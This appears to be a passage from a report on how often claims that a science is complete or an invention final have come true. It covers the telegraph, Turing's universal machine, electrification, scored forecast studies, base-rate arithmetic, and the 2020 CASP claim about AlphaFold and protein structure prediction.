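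People expected the telegraph to prevent wars by letting nations communicate. When the first cable across the Atlantic opened in August 1858, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote in *The Story of the Telegraph* that it was impossible that "old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist" when all nations could exchange thoughts. The cable failed within weeks, and the American Civil War began less than three years later between states that had been connected by telegraph for over a decade. In 1912 Guglielmo Marconi predicted that radio would make war impossible by making it ridiculous.

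Fast messages can prevent battles that happen only because news of peace arrives late. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because they didn't know that diplomats had signed a peace treaty two weeks earlier. But most wars come from conflicting aims, and telegrams could make those conflicts worse. In 1870, Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between the Prussian king and the French ambassador so that it sounded insulting, and released it to the press. France declared war within a week. The telegraph was much better at carrying news than at preventing war. After engineers laid a lasting Atlantic cable in 1866, cotton traders in New York could learn Liverpool prices within a day instead of waiting about ten days for a ship.

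### Turing's universal machine

The best-founded claim that one machine could replace many came from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), he set out to describe exactly what a person can work out by following rules, and arrived at a machine that can do everything that any machine of its class can do. This property is called universality. His argument goes like this:

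1. Imagine a machine with a long tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds a symbol. The machine looks at one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of internal states.
2. A table of rules tells it what to do for each state and symbol: what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, a machine that adds one to a number written as a row of strokes needs only two rules. If the square holds a stroke, move right. If it is blank, write a stroke and stop.
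3. The table is finite, so a person can write the rules themselves in symbols and put them on a tape.
4. Turing then designed a single machine that reads another machine's table from its tape, finds the rule that applies, carries it out on a copy of the other machine's tape, and repeats this for each step.

Turing's universal machine can do the job of any other Turing machine once it has that machine's table of instructions. A computer running a program works on the same principle, except that its memory is limited.

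In a 1948 report, Turing concluded that people would not need a different machine for each job because "a single one will suffice". Engineers would no longer have to build new machines, and office workers would write programs instead. The claim has held for the domain he gave it, work that consists of changing symbols according to rules. In 1936 he had already proved that no such machine can solve certain problems, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever print a particular symbol. In 1950 he added that the single machine was enough "considerations of speed apart".

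### How computers absorbed other devices

In June 1948, engineers at Manchester ran the first program stored in a computer's electronic memory, but computers took another half-century to replace most of the devices they now imitate.

Calculators changed first because they needed little memory. In 1972 Hewlett-Packard began selling the HP-35, a pocket scientific calculator, for $395. By the end of the decade manufacturers had nearly stopped making slide rules and mechanical calculators. Phones later made a separate calculator unnecessary for most people, although schools still want calculators for examinations because phones can do too much.

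Typewriters lasted longer, because a typist who switched to a computer also needed a screen, a printer and somewhere to store the text. Smith Corona, a leading American typewriter maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

The Manchester machine had a main memory of 1,024 binary digits, far too few for a photograph. A colour picture sharp enough for an ordinary small print has about two million dots and takes about 52 million digits to record without compression, enough to fill about 50,000 such memories. In 1975 Steven Sasson of Kodak built a digital camera that recorded only 10,000 dots, in black and white, and took 23 seconds to save a picture on a cassette. Digital cameras began to outsell film cameras in the early 2000s, and then phones replaced most digital cameras. Manufacturers shipped about 121 million digital cameras in 2010, but only about 8 million in 2023.

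Maps were easy to copy onto a computer but not very useful there until the computer could determine its location. That required a network of satellites carrying atomic clocks, and receivers cheap enough to put in a phone. Many drivers used paper maps until the 2000s and 2010s, when satellite navigation devices and then smartphones with built-in receivers became common.

In each case the computer took over the part of the job that involved symbols, and other inventions had to do the rest. A program can sharpen a picture, but it can't gather light, so a phone still needs a lens and a sensor. Computers haven't replaced the washing machine or the bicycle, because cleaning clothes and carrying people take more than manipulating symbols. Even within computing, engineers keep designing specialised chips for graphics and other heavy work, because an ordinary processor would take much longer to do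 the same calculations and use more electricity.

### Why older rivals survive

A machine that can do everything in principle may still cost too much to use for most things. A film can convey nearly anything in a textbook, but a school would have had to pay for a projector and a dark room to replace books that children could carry. A molecular assembler might someday make a wooden chair atom by atom, but a carpenter would probably remain cheaper for a long time. Computers overcame this problem only because chip makers kept reducing the cost of computation for decades, at a rate few other technologies have matched.

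Rival technologies also improve, sometimes because of the competition. Soon after Edison began selling electric light, the Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach developed the gas mantle, a fine mesh of metal oxides that glows brightly in a flame. It gave several times as much light from the same amount of gas, and gas lighting survived in many towns well into the twentieth century. Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in April 1954, five months before Strauss's speech, but hardly anyone took solar power seriously as a rival to nuclear power at first. Solar panels now produce about as much of the world's electricity as nuclear stations do.

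### Electricity and the inventions it required

The most successful inventions also create work for other inventors. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across the economy and that leads to many further inventions. In American factories, much else had to change before electricity became useful.

Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. The share was about a quarter in 1909, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

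A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to the machines. Managers had to put machines where the belts could reach them, often on several floors, and the whole shaft had to turn even if only a few machines were working. Many factory owners who first adopted electricity replaced the steam engine with one large motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little.

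The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, spread the factory over one floor, and switch off whatever they weren't using. Removing the belts made room for overhead cranes and better lighting. But owners needed small, cheap, reliable motors, and often new buildings, and few wanted to scrap a steam engine that still worked. American manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power station opened. Economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) compares this delay to the slow effect of computers on productivity.

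Electricity largely replaced steam engines on the factory floor, but steam turbines still generate about half of the world's electricity. Electricity also created new problems, since companies needed transformers to send power over long distances and meters to charge for it. Cheap current made it practical to extract aluminium on a large scale, using a process that Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered independently in 1886, and aircraft designers later depended on the metal. Radios, refrigerators and computers all needed electricity, but inventors still had to work out how to use it in each of them. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be different, if anyone built one, because it could do that inventing itself.

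## How often such claims came true

Famous quotations are an unreliable guide to how often such claims failed. Researchers have several times scored whole lists of technology forecasts, including the unremarkable ones, but nobody seems to have done this for claims that a science is finished or an invention final. The scores are therefore only indirect evidence about those claims.

### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

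In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight judges score the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), each judge separately rated every forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and a forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. About 45 of the 100 passed. The judges gave high marks to the forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and computers throughout business, and their lowest marks to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

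Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. They also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is five to one in favour, or 83 per cent, so they must have thought the main list even more likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He finds it harder to say whether 45 per cent was a poor score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same innovations.

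*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also required the predicted date to be roughly right. The event had to happen within 30 per cent of the predicted waiting time, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, by that rule, 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. An undated prediction of a final technology may therefore be a little more reliable about whether the technology will be built than the 14 per cent suggests.

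Mullins, who had worked on the earlier study, applied the same rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) to 435 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. All of them looked at least ten years ahead. Of the 128 about technology, 47 (37 per cent) succeeded. Across all subjects, the success rate this time barely changed with how far ahead the forecasts looked, at 34 per cent for ten-year forecasts and 36 per cent for those of more than twenty years. But the rule is more lenient for longer forecasts, since a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years and still pass. Some of the forecasts also predicted very little. A 1964 RAND study forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

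Kott and Perconti's own study produced a much higher figure, an average score of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020, taken from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Technologies for gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, while weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap. About 80 per cent of forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field.

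The result differs from Fye's partly because the test was easier. A technology passed if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. Passing is weak evidence that a technology is final, since Edison's teaching films would have passed easily even though teachers kept their books. Kott and Perconti also admit that they didn't count technologies the forecasters had failed to foresee, and any such invention would refute a claim that nothing more will come.

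A claim that one invention will replace the rest comes true only if the invention works and its rivals then disappear. An ordinary forecast predicts only that the invention will work. If the invention has a 40 per cent chance of working, and a working version has an even chance of replacing its rivals, the claim has a 20 per cent chance of coming true. The scores for ordinary forecasts are therefore better read as a rough upper limit for final-technology claims than as an estimate of how often they succeed.

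### How much the scorer matters

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. He asked the firm Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports that, of the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Asimov got 23 of 52 right (44 per cent), Clarke 129 of 277 (47 per cent) and Heinlein 19 of 60 (32 per cent).

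These percentages leave out predictions Arb found ambiguous or nearly right. If those count as misses, the scores drop to 35, 40 and 28 per cent. The difficulty of the predictions affects the scores even more. Among those Arb rated as hard to make at the time, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. Heinlein's correct predictions included one that nobody would travel through time.

Futurists do much worse under stricter scoring. Ray Kurzweil's admirers say 86 per cent of his predictions came true, but scoring the same list as he worded it gives about 7 per cent. Similar scoring gives 3 per cent for Michio Kaku, who lost the bet on a unified theory. Karnofsky cites more lenient scorings of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, in which those for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, and those for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as they were right.

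Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a small trial in which a language model rescored predictions from one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both scored, and was generally harsher. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) found a few systematic studies of long-range forecasts and concluded that they all shared many of the same limitations. For example, forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and their forecasts were often too vague to score.

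A hit rate for forecasts therefore means little without the scorer's rules. But even generous scorers usually find that about half or more of forecasts made decades ahead were wrong, except when they check only whether a technology exists at all.

### Sudden leaps that were not final

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) addresses a related question, how often an invention far surpasses everything before it. It measured sudden jumps in years of ordinary progress. If a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose by 200 at once, the jump was worth 100 years. Of the 38 trends examined, 12 (32 per cent) had a clear jump of at least 100 years. The researchers treat this share as an upper limit for technology in general because they picked trends that they expected to contain jumps.

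*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind these jumps. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, while the best earlier explosives released about twice as much. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Atlantic telegraph of 1858 carried short messages far faster than a ship, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

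None of the ten inventions was final. Armies still use ordinary explosives, and engineers have built faster cables and bigger ships. An invention can be a century ahead on one measure and still have rivals, because its users also care about other things. The study can't show how often a technology replaces its rivals gradually, as digital cameras replaced film.

### The historical cases by kind

The historical cases are a smaller and messier sample than the scored lists, but they are the kind of claim this report is about. The table counts each claim separately, so Cook, who made two, appears twice. It omits remarks that nobody made, such as those attributed to Kelvin, Stewart and Duell. It also omits claims too vague or conditional to score, such as Lagrange's, and claims that are still unsettled, such as Horgan's, Gordon's and Drexler's.

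| Kind of claim | Held | Held within a narrower domain | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laws of nature are known, or soon will be | Dirac on chemistry; Hawking on everyday life | Newton's laws as final | The opinion Maxwell reported; Jolly; Michelson; Born; Hawking on a complete theory; Atkins |
| A field has little or nothing left to find | Cook on the southern continent; Stent on heredity; the elements up to uranium; the list of finite simple groups; Tarski on elementary geometry; the rules of first-order logic | The introduction to Cook's third voyage, on Australia's coast; no new continents after Antarctica | Kant; Diderot; Newcomb; Stent on biology; Flinders; Cook on sailing farther south; Gorenstein on the proof about simple groups |
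| A practical problem is solved for good | Smallpox | Lucas on depressions | Burnet in 1962; Weber's adviser on infections; polio by 2000 |
| One invention will replace others, or end war | Turing on the universal machine | Laurence on nuclear fuel | Strauss; Edison on schoolbooks; Edison on theatres; The Last One; Gatling; Nobel; Briggs and Maverick on the telegraph; Marconi |

Only one of the ten claims about inventions, or 10 per cent, held as its author worded it. With so few cases, a single different outcome would double that proportion or reduce it to zero. Laplace's rule of succession gives a more cautious estimate. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it puts the chance of success next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as if there had been one extra success and one extra failure.

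Laplace derived the rule by assuming that, before any trials, every success rate *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, each rate gets a weight proportional to *p*^*s*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*), which is larger for rates that fit the results better. The weighted average of *p* is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

| Kind of claim | Held | Scored | Rate if a narrower domain counts as failure | Rate if it counts as success |
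|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of nature | 2 | 9 | 3/11 = 27% | 4/11 = 36% |
| Nothing left to find | 6 | 15 | 7/17 = 41% | 9/17 = 53% |
| Practical problems | 1 | 5 | 2/7 = 29% | 3/7 = 43% |
| Inventions | 1 | 10 | 2/12 = 17% | 3/12 = 25% |
| All | 10 | 39 | 11/41 = 27% | 16/41 = 39% |

The stricter rates better reflect what people said, since a claim that is true over only part of its range is false as worded. They are still very rough. On Laplace's assumptions, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true rate for inventions is between 3 and 36 per cent.

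The calculation also treats every case as a separate trial, although some were related. Gatling, Nobel, Marconi and the two telegraph enthusiasts all made much the same mistake about why countries fight. Counting their four claims as one failure leaves one success in seven cases and raises the calculated rate from 17 to 22 per cent.

### Correcting for what people remember

A hypothetical anthology contains three claims that came true and nine that failed. If it included half of all failed claims but only a tenth of those that came true, there were 18 failures and 30 successes in total. In that case, 62.5 per cent of all such claims came true, compared with 25 per cent of those in the anthology.

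The true odds that a claim held are the observed odds multiplied by how many times more likely failures are to be remembered than successes. The table has 10 claims that held as worded and 29 that didn't. If failures were twice as likely to be remembered, the corrected success rate is 41 per cent, and if they were five times as likely, it is 63 per cent. For claims about inventions, the observed odds are 1 to 9, so even a ratio of five raises the success rate only to 36 per cent.

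Nobody has measured the ratio, but the scored forecasts suggest that it is at most about seven for inventions. A higher ratio would mean that final-technology claims came true more often than Kahn and Wiener's ordinary forecasts, which is hard to believe because much more has to be true for a final-technology claim to hold.

The bias can also favor successes. Mathematicians remember the finished list of simple groups and forget most announced proofs that failed within a week. Three of the six correct claims that a field had nothing left to find come from mathematics and logic. If correct claims of this kind are twice as likely to be remembered as failed ones, adjusting for that lowers the ratio of successes to failures from 6:9 to 3:9, and the success rate from 40 to 25 per cent.

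### Choosing what to compare

Suppose someone announces that a new machine will be the last invention. The estimated chance that the announcement is right is 17 per cent if based on the other claims about inventions, and 27 per cent if based on all 39 cases. Other reference classes are just as easy to defend.

If the announcement includes a date, it should be compared with past claims that gave a date, even a loose one. Diderot, Born, Hawking, Atkins, Strauss, Laurence, Edison on schoolbooks and the polio campaign all did so, and none of their claims came true as worded. With no successes in eight cases, the estimated chance of success is 1/10, or 10 per cent. This comparison is a little harsh, because a dated claim can fail merely by being late.

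A supporter might prefer to compare the machine with claims that rested on a proof or a systematic search: Cook's southern continent, the elements, smallpox, first-order logic, elementary geometry, Turing's machine, and Gorenstein's two claims about simple groups. Seven of the eight held, which gives 8/10, or 80 per cent, by the rule of succession. But anyone choosing this group already knows which claims held, and may decide afterwards that the successful ones had better evidence. The supporter would also need a proof or search that covers invention itself, since Turing's proof covers only work with symbols.

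So the same announcement can have a base rate of 10, 17, 27 or 80 per cent, all calculated correctly. The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1866. Every event belongs to countless classes, and the classes most similar to it usually contain the fewest cases. The closest class here, machines that can do all further inventing, is empty. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives 1/2, which is just the assumption Laplace started with.

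### An event that can happen only once

The absence of any past last invention raises a serious objection to using the historical record at all. A last invention can by definition happen only once, so anyone who asks whether it is coming must be living before it. They would find none in the past whether it was a year away or would never happen, so finding none doesn't show that it will never happen.

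The objection is right that we can't infer from the absence of earlier last inventions whether one will ever come, but we can infer something about how hard one is to produce. Researchers have been trying to build machines with general intelligence since about 1956. If each year of work had carried a 10 per cent chance of producing the last invention, the chance of seventy years without one would be about 1 in 1,600. With a 1 per cent chance each year, it would be about 1 in 2. The long wait therefore almost rules out the higher figure but is only weak evidence against the lower one. Both calculations assume that the chance stays the same from year to year, which is doubtful when researchers' tools are improving quickly.

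The table is also still relevant despite the objection, because it counts claims rather than last inventions. It measures how well people judge whether a device will make others unnecessary. Strauss considered the fuel but gave too little thought to the power stations and wires, and someone announcing a last invention could just as easily overlook what else it would need.

A first success always follows a record with none. Smallpox was eradicated after campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, malaria and yaws had all fallen short. No successes in four attempts gives an estimated success rate of 1/6, or 17 per cent, the same as for inventions.

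### How direct evidence should change a low base rate

The members of the commission that certified the end of smallpox didn't rely on that 17 per cent, because they had direct evidence. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine evidence with a base rate:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

AI Impacts recommends using its own figures for sudden jumps in this way, as a baseline to adjust with evidence about AI.

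For smallpox, a starting probability of 17 per cent means odds of 1 to 5 that the virus had gone. The evidence was two years of searching without finding a case. If the virus had gone, this result was certain. If it was still spreading, more than forty patients in a row must have escaped notice. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance of being missed, the chance of missing forty would be 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. That figure is too low, because one remote district might have hidden them all. But even if the chance were 1 in 100, the evidence would multiply the odds by 100, raising them to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent.

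Kant's evidence that logic was complete was much weaker. He should have expected two thousand years without an advance if logic was complete, but there was also perhaps an 80 per cent chance of this if logicians were looking in the wrong places. The lack of advances was therefore only 1.25 times as likely (1/0.8) if logic was complete. This raises the probability from 41 per cent, the figure for claims that a field has nothing left to find, to only 47 per cent.

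The same arithmetic applies to a claim that an AI system is the last invention, again starting from odds of 1 to 5. Suppose the system solves a famous mathematical problem. A machine able to do all further inventing would almost certainly solve it, but so might one that was brilliant at mathematics and left most other inventing to people. If the second kind of machine had a 50 per cent chance of solving it, the solution doubles the odds that the claim is true, raising the probability from 17 to 29 per cent.

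Now suppose the system designs, builds and improves everything it needs for several years without human help, including its own successors and the factories that make them. If this had only a 2 per cent chance of happening while people were still needed as inventors, the odds would rise about fiftyfold, to 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. Someone who started at 10 per cent, the figure for dated claims, would reach 85 per cent, and someone who started at 27 per cent, the figure for all cases, would reach 95 per cent. With only the mathematical result, they would be at 18 and 42 per cent, so their choice of reference class would still matter a great deal.

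## Warning signs, and signs that a claim may hold

Many of the old claims had weaknesses that people could have noticed at the time, and several of the claims that held had visible strengths. The table turns these into eight warning signs and four favourable ones, for judging a new claim before its outcome is known. None is reliable, so the table gives each sign a case that fits it and a case that doesn't.

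| Warning sign | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The claim slides from one domain to everything | Stent knew how cells copy genes, and concluded that biology would soon have no deep problems | Physicists had tested quantum mechanics on only a few simple atoms and molecules when Dirac extended it to all of chemistry |
| Nobody can say what would show that the field is complete | Kant on logic | Stent had no such test for the mechanism of heredity either, but that claim held |
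| The speaker treats a known anomaly as a detail | Newcomb and Mercury's orbit | Herzberg's first measurement of the hydrogen molecule disagreed with quantum theory, and the measurement was wrong |
| New instruments are opening unexplored ranges | Biologists were just getting the enzymes that cut and join DNA when Stent wrote | Colliders have reached far higher energies since Hawking said that physicists knew the laws of everyday life |
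| The problem can adapt to the remedy | Malaria returned to India partly because mosquitoes became resistant to DDT | The smallpox virus never evolved a way round its vaccine |
| The speaker assumes that whatever is possible will be cheap | Strauss on nuclear electricity | Turing set speed aside, and chip makers later made computing cheap enough |
| A forecast has no deadline | Weinberg's hope for a final theory can't fail, however long physicists wait | Turing gave no date, but one kind of machine did prove sufficient |
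| The speaker gains if people believe the claim | Edison on films in schools | Gorenstein had organised much of the work on simple groups, and the list was right |

| Favourable sign | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| People can go through the whole domain | The elements up to uranium | Most anatomy textbooks left out a layer of a jaw muscle |
| There is a proof or an agreed test | The rules of first-order logic | Gorenstein announced a proof that had a large gap |
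| Independent people have checked | The commission that certified the end of smallpox | Astronomers in many countries confirmed Newton's law of gravitation for two centuries |
| Replacement is already under way in many uses | Electric motors were already replacing steam engines in many American factories before 1920 | Films were already taking audiences from theatres when Edison said the stage was doomed |

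The sign about deadlines needs the most care. None of the ten claims that held had a deadline, but nine of them described something people had already found or done, so they didn't need one. A missing deadline is therefore a fault only in a forecast, where it makes the claim harder to score but no less likely to be true.

A speaker's stake in a claim matters most when nobody else can check it, as with Edison's figures for teaching films. It matters less for Gorenstein's proof, which other group theorists could check.

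If a field has no closure test, a reader can at least ask what its experts can do with their knowledge. Adam Mastroianni recalls in Experimental History that a leading expert on prejudice advised him not to study it because there wasn't much left to learn. Years later, researchers invited anyone to suggest ways of reducing hostility between American Democrats and Republicans, and tested the most promising ideas. A 2017 Heineken commercial reduced hostility the most. This result makes the expert's confidence hard to justify, though it doesn't prove that psychologists have more to discover about prejudice, since they might understand it and still be unable to change it.

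### The difficulty of imagining change

Nickles uses "end-of-history fallacy" to mean assuming, without adequate argument, that a mature science has only routine work ahead. He compares this to the mistake of Hegel, Marx and Francis Fukuyama, who thought deeply about history but expected it to reach a final stage. Writers often leave the assumption unstated because they haven't considered the alternative. Nobody can describe a distant discovery in detail beforehand, so the future seems to hold fewer discoveries than the past.

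Nickles adds that even without more revolutions, small changes could accumulate over a long enough time to make science almost unrecognizable. If so, Horgan could be right that only additions remain but wrong about how different science will eventually look.

An argument that commits the fallacy can still have a true conclusion. A geographer in 1900 who ruled out another Antarctica only because he couldn't imagine one would have been right for a bad reason. Nickles concedes that researchers can sometimes rightly call a specialty finished, relying on what he terms "heuristic appraisal", a judgement of how fruitful a line of work will be. This concession doesn't extend easily to whole sciences, because he thinks a living science keeps producing new frontiers at least as difficult as the old ones.

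He also suspects that the fallacy makes funders such as the US National Science Foundation too cautious about long-term projects that might transform a field. If he is right, claiming that a field is complete could help make it look complete, because researchers make fewer discoveries in fields that nobody funds.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in how people think about themselves. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the first study, 7,519 people recruited through a French television show's website filled in a short personality questionnaire. They then filled it in again, some randomly assigned to answer as they would have ten years earlier and the others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared expected and remembered changes over the same decade of life, such as the changes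 18-year-olds expected by 28 and those 28-year-olds remembered since 18.

At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered. The same pattern appeared in the answers of 2,717 people asked about their values and 7,130 asked about preferences such as their favourite food and the name of their best friend. In a smaller study of 170 people, those asked about their current favourite band would pay an average of $129 to see it in ten years, while those asked about their favourite band of ten years ago would pay only $80 to see it now.

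The older people might have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check, the researchers used an American survey that had measured 3,808 people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely each person's two sets of answers agreed, on a scale where 1 would mean no change. The figure was 0.52 for the Americans' actual change, 0.51 for remembered change in the French sample and 0.65 for predicted change. So people seemed to remember roughly the right amount of change but predict too little.

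Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, was not convinced, because the researchers never followed the people who made the predictions to see how much they changed, and the American survey used a different questionnaire. He also thought the concert comparison was unfair, because people know what their old favourite band has done since and may already have seen it many times.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more basic objection, which Berreby explains. Suppose each of five preferences has a 40 per cent chance of changing within ten years. The best guess for each is that it will stay the same, so a careful person predicts no changes. Yet two will change on average, and if they change independently, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will. Predicting no change in each preference therefore doesn't show that someone expects no change overall. The researchers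 had partly dealt with this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, and they still found the gap.

Ellenberg's arithmetic also applies to science. If a field has a hundred conceivable discoveries ahead of it, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being real, a scientist should bet against each one. But the chance that none is real is only about 0.6 per cent. So scientists who rightly doubt each idea they hear can still be wrong to conclude that little remains to be discovered.

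The psychological finding that people expect to change little in the future may not apply to whole sciences. SciTechDaily reports the social psychologist Leaf Van Boven's remark that people don't hold this belief about others, so scientists may not hold it about their fields either. Oleg Urminsky and colleagues at the Chicago Booth business school found that people do expect to change, but mostly for the better. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people may mistake the difficulty of imagining a change for evidence that it is unlikely. That would also explain Nickles's fallacy, but their data can't show whether it causes even the personal illusion.

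### The risk of finding patterns by chance

The twelve signs come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. Of the 39 scored claims, 29 did not hold as worded, so meaningless patterns are easy to find. For example, all five claims whose first author's surname begins with B or N failed (Born, Briggs, Burnet, Newcomb and Nobel). The chance that five claims picked at random from the 39 would all have failed is about one in five, so anyone who tried eight meaningless signs like this could expect one or two to match only failed claims.

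The twelve signs, unlike surnames, could plausibly affect whether a claim is true. A mosquito that becomes resistant to an insecticide makes malaria harder to control. But hindsight influences which signs a case seems to show. Mercury's orbit now looks like an ignored warning, but at the time it looked much like the irregularities in the motion of Uranus, which Neptune had explained.

The signs also overlap. A claim that has no agreed test is hard to check independently, so a reader who adds up the signs will count the same weakness twice.

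A fairer check is to apply the list to a claim that wasn't used to write it, with only what people knew when the claim was made. The 2020 announcement about protein structures is a good candidate because it stated its domain and measure clearly, and researchers have tested it repeatedly since.

### Predicting the structure of single proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take years. In 1961 Christian Anfinsen showed that the order of the amino acids fixes the shape, with some exceptions, so people should in principle be able to calculate the shape from the order.

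Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested such calculations every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Teams receive only the order of the amino acids and submit predicted shapes, which independent assessors compare with the measured ones. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, describe the contest as doubly blind in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

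CASP published the results of that round on 30 November 2020 in *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research*. AlphaFold, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, had predicted about two-thirds of the protein shapes with roughly the accuracy of experiments. Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, said the problem was "largely solved for single proteins". According to a note, the test did not cover complexes, in which several proteins fit together.

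The measure was the global distance test, which scores predictions from 0 to 100. An assessor lays the predicted shape over the measured one and finds the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their measured positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. Above 90, the remaining differences are about as large as the experimental errors. AlphaFold scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets.

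Others soon broadened the claim. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on protein prediction, wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the organisers had declared the problem solved for single chains, which dropped the word "largely". By the following July, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021), a review he co-wrote, said the organisers had announced that DeepMind had "solved" the protein-folding problem, which also dropped the limit to single chains. AlphaFold predicts a chain's final shape, but the folding problem also includes how the chain reaches it.

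On the evidence available in December 2020, the organisers' version had three of the four favourable signs, at least in part. People could list the known proteins, though biologists kept finding more. There was an agreed measure with a threshold, and independent assessors had applied it. The fourth sign, replacement, had not begun because DeepMind had not yet released the program.

The organisers' version also showed few warning signs. They limited it to single proteins and reported that a third of targets fell short, and proteins don't change shape in response to predictions. DeepMind gained from the announcement, but its staff didn't score the predictions. The main weakness was that the claim rested on a sample of about a hundred proteins. Even if the organisers had chosen them at random, a type that makes up 1 per cent of all proteins would have had a 37 per cent chance of being absent.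 Overall, the list supported the narrow claim and counted against the broader versions.

### How the protein claim stands in 2026

The narrow claim about single proteins has held. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that accuracy on single proteins improved slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. They think accuracy can't improve much further for most proteins because the measured shapes are uncertain. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) see almost no room for improvement in predicting the path of the main chain in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*.

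Large proteins are still harder. In 21 cases in 2024, even the best prediction scored below 90, and 18 of these came from proteins with at least 500 amino acids. The scoring measure partly explains this, because small errors add up along a long chain. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that at least one team got the overall fold right for every protein, and called the problem "nearly solved".

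One of the worst failures they examined involved a piece of a bird virus protein that the laboratory had cut partway through a section. Most programs predicted that the cut section would stick out as a long helix, as it probably does in the whole protein. In the experiment, it folded back and joined a flat sheet. Current programs often predict the same shape for a damaged chain as for an intact one, which matters for studying how mutations cause disease.

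"Largely solved" is compatible with these failures, but also with many others, so the word "largely" made the claim easier to defend. The list of signs has therefore passed only one fairly easy test, scored by people who already know the result.

When the organisers of the CASP contest asked laboratories for proteins for the 2026 round, they advised that a protein was probably too easy if the latest AlphaFold could model it well. They wanted large proteins, membrane proteins, and proteins with few known relatives. A lower average score in 2026 would therefore not show that the programs had got worse. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first on single proteins. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects the best result. Yuan and colleagues found that most teams were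 weak at selecting the best result.

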